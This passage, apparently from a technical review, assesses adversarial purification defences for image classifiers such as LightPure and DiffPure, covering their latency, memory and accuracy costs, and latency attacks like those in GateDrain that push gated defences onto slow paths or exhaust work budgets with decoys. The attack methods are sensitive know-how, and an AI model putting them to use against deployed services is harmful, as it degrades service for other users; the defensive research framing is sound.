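3. Add noise to this estimate to get $x_1'$, an imitation of $x_1$.
4. Show a second network, the discriminator, $x_2$ together with either $x_1$ or $x_1'$, and train it to tell which of the two it received.
5. Train the generator to fool the discriminator while keeping $x_1'$ similar to $x_1$ in brightness, contrast and structure.

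At inference, the input image replaces $x_1$. LightPure adds noise once and runs the generator once, without the discriminator. When Khalili and colleagues added noise only once during training, instead of twice, the generator mostly learned to copy its input, and robustness fell by more than half. GDMP's guidance and the GAN search had failed in much the same way.

LightPure takes about 200 milliseconds per image on the board, averaged over 1,000 images processed one at a time. Khalili and colleagues report that it is up to ten times as fast as DiffPure, which they ran with only 10 to 30 denoising steps. But 200 milliseconds is twice the driving limit, and most of their tests used 32-by-32-pixel images. A full camera image in the MLPerf benchmark can have 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, or 8,100 times as many. LightPure would be better suited to a classifier that reads small crops, such as the German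 road signs in one of its test sets.

The purifier takes 174 MB, about 2% of the board's memory. That equals the storage for its 45.6 million parameters at four bytes each, so it excludes the activations. Khalili and colleagues report no energy measurements, which a designer of battery-powered drones would want.

LightPure lowered accuracy on clean images by about 4 points on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on road signs. To measure robustness, Khalili and colleagues used a version of AutoAttack made for randomised defences, with exact gradients and 20 EOT runs per step. They tested three levels of knowledge:

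- In the black-box test, the attacker knew nothing about the classifier or the purifier.
- In the grey-box test, the attacker knew both designs but prepared the images on a different classifier. LightPure kept more than 80% accuracy on average.
- In the white-box test, the attacker had full access to both networks. This did more damage on CIFAR-10 than on road signs.

Khalili and colleagues consider the grey-box test the most realistic, because full access would require physical possession of the device. This seems too optimistic for a product on sale, since an attacker could buy one and try to extract the networks from it. The researchers also planned to publish their code.

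This was a laboratory demonstration. Khalili and colleagues prepared the attacked images on a server and measured only the computation on the board, with no camera or vehicle involved. The robustness figures for the other purifiers also come from research tests, not from services with real users.

### Obstacles besides speed

Every defence that lowers clean accuracy does most of its damage on harmless inputs. On a million clean images, LightPure's 4-point loss on CIFAR-10 would mean 40,000 extra mistakes. Let $a$ be the clean accuracy a defence loses, $g$ the accuracy it gains under attack, and $w$ the cost of a mistake on an attacked image relative to one on a clean image. The defence does more good than harm only if the share of attacked images is larger than

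$$p = \frac{a}{a + w\,g}.$$

DiffPure lowers accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images by about 6 points and raises it by about 45 points against an attacker with exact gradients. If all mistakes are equally harmful, it reduces overall harm only when more than 12% of images are attacked. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the threshold falls to about one image in 750.

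A gate reduces the loss of clean accuracy but doesn't eliminate it. When Malik and colleagues applied AOM, the CLIP defence that averages noisy copies, to every image at its strongest setting, clean accuracy fell from 76.1% to 53.9%. With their drift gate, it was 72.9%, which is still 32,000 more mistakes per million clean images than with no defence.

Randomised defences can also give different answers for the same image. If 10% of purifications lead to the wrong label, two runs disagree 18% of the time. This makes faults hard to reproduce, and a user whose photograph was rejected could upload it again. An operator could derive the random numbers from the image and a secret key, so that the same file always gets the same answer, but an attacker could still get new random numbers by changing one pixel.

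Many defences also require the operator to maintain a second network. LightPure's generator has 53 times as many parameters as the CIFAR-10 classifier it protects. It also has to be trained separately for each dataset, with trials at several noise levels to find the best one. DiffPure avoids some of this work because it can use an existing diffusion model. An operator who changes the camera or adds new kinds of images has to check that either purifier still preserves the features the classifier uses.

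The CLIP defences also depend heavily on keeping the method secret, but staff, published code or patient probing can reveal it. Replacing a leaked defence takes longer than replacing a leaked password, because the operator has to choose, tune and test another defence.

### Slowing a service down on purpose

An attacker may want to slow a service down rather than make its output wrong. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that the US standards agency NIST treats attacks on availability as a separate category from attacks on correctness. Unlike a purifier that takes the same number of steps for every image, a gated defence gives an attacker a way to make a single image slower, because some images take much longer than others.

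In *A Panda?*, Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) demonstrated an attack that slows down networks designed to stop early once they are confident. They adapted PGD to make the network uncertain at every possible stopping point. The attack removed 90% to 100% of the benefit of stopping early, and multiplied latency by 1.5 to 5 in a set-up where a small device passes unfinished work to the cloud. Ordinary adversarial examples did not cause this slowdown, and often made the networks confident in the wrong answer, so they stopped sooner.

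A gated defence is easier to slow down, because its gate is designed to send adversarial examples down the slow path. An attacker can run ordinary PGD on public CLIP and submit the resulting images. Each flagged image takes about six times as long as a clean one with CSR, and about 15 times as long with Backdoor as Probe.

*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect on other users. In its setup, a gate keeps high-confidence images on a small device and sends uncertain ones to a larger model in the cloud. Perturbations of up to 8/255 raised the share sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%, without any extra requests. An attacker who could see only where each image went and tried at most 30 changes per image still raised the share to 88.5%.

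They then simulated a cloud server close to its capacity, with half of the requests coming from attackers. The 99th-percentile latency of other users' requests rose by a factor of 10.5. With other arrival patterns, the factor ranged from 2.3 to 12.8.

One search of preprints found no slowdown experiment on a purifier's gate, but the arithmetic suggests that such an attack could increase the load by a larger factor than the attack in *GateDrain*. That attack could only about double the load on the cloud, because nearly half of clean images already went there. A purifier's gate normally flags few clean images, so the purifier's load starts much lower relative to its maximum. Suppose DiffPure sits behind a gate that wrongly flags 4.6% of clean images. At a million clean images a day, purification would occupy 5.6 GPUs. If attackers supplied 5% of the images and the gate flagged them all, the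 load would double to about 11 GPUs.

The natural remedy is a work budget, which limits how many images can enter the slow path. The operator must then decide what to do with a suspicious image when the budget runs out. Classifying it without the defence would be dangerous, because an attacker could use up the budget with decoys and then submit the image they want misclassified. Rejecting or delaying it is safer but also affects harmless images that the gate flags by mistake.

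Per-user limits help against a single attacker but not against one with many accounts. The remedy in *GateDrain* therefore also reserves capacity for logged-in users and serves them first. In a simulated flood from 250 fake identities, logged-in users missed a 100-millisecond deadline on 0.1% of their cloud requests, while anonymous users missed it on 90.5%.

A gate makes average latency misleading even without an attack. If it flags more than 0.1% of clean images, the slowest 0.1% all take the slow path. Batching can spread the delay to images that were not flagged. With a false-alarm rate of 4.6%, 95% of batches of 64 clean images contain at least one flagged image, and all 64 users wait for it if the service returns the batch together.

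### What a paper should report

An operator who has to decide whether to deploy a defence needs the following:

- The hardware, image size and numerical precision, with the time of the undefended model on the same machine. A slowdown multiple alone can't be converted into a number of GPUs.
- The batch size, with results for single images and for the largest batch that fits in memory. The first gives the latency and the second the best throughput.
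- Median and tail latency. Shojaei and colleagues use the 99.9th percentile for driving tasks, and Lin, Zhang and colleagues recommend the 99.99th. Estimating either takes far more than the 1,000 timings behind LightPure's average, since only one of those lies beyond the 99.9th percentile.
- For a gated defence, the latency of both paths, the share of clean and attacked images that take the slow one, and the result of an attack that tries to open the gate.
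- Peak memory, including activations and any second network, and energy per image for devices that run on batteries.
- Accuracy on clean images with and without the defence, and how often repeated runs give different labels.
- Accuracy under a defence-aware attack on the complete system, with the number of images, attack steps and EOT runs. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), which applies gated purification to sound recordings, sets a useful example by including the gate's decision in the attack. It still relies on BPDA's identity approximation, so an attack with exact gradients should accompany such a test wherever the defence allows one.
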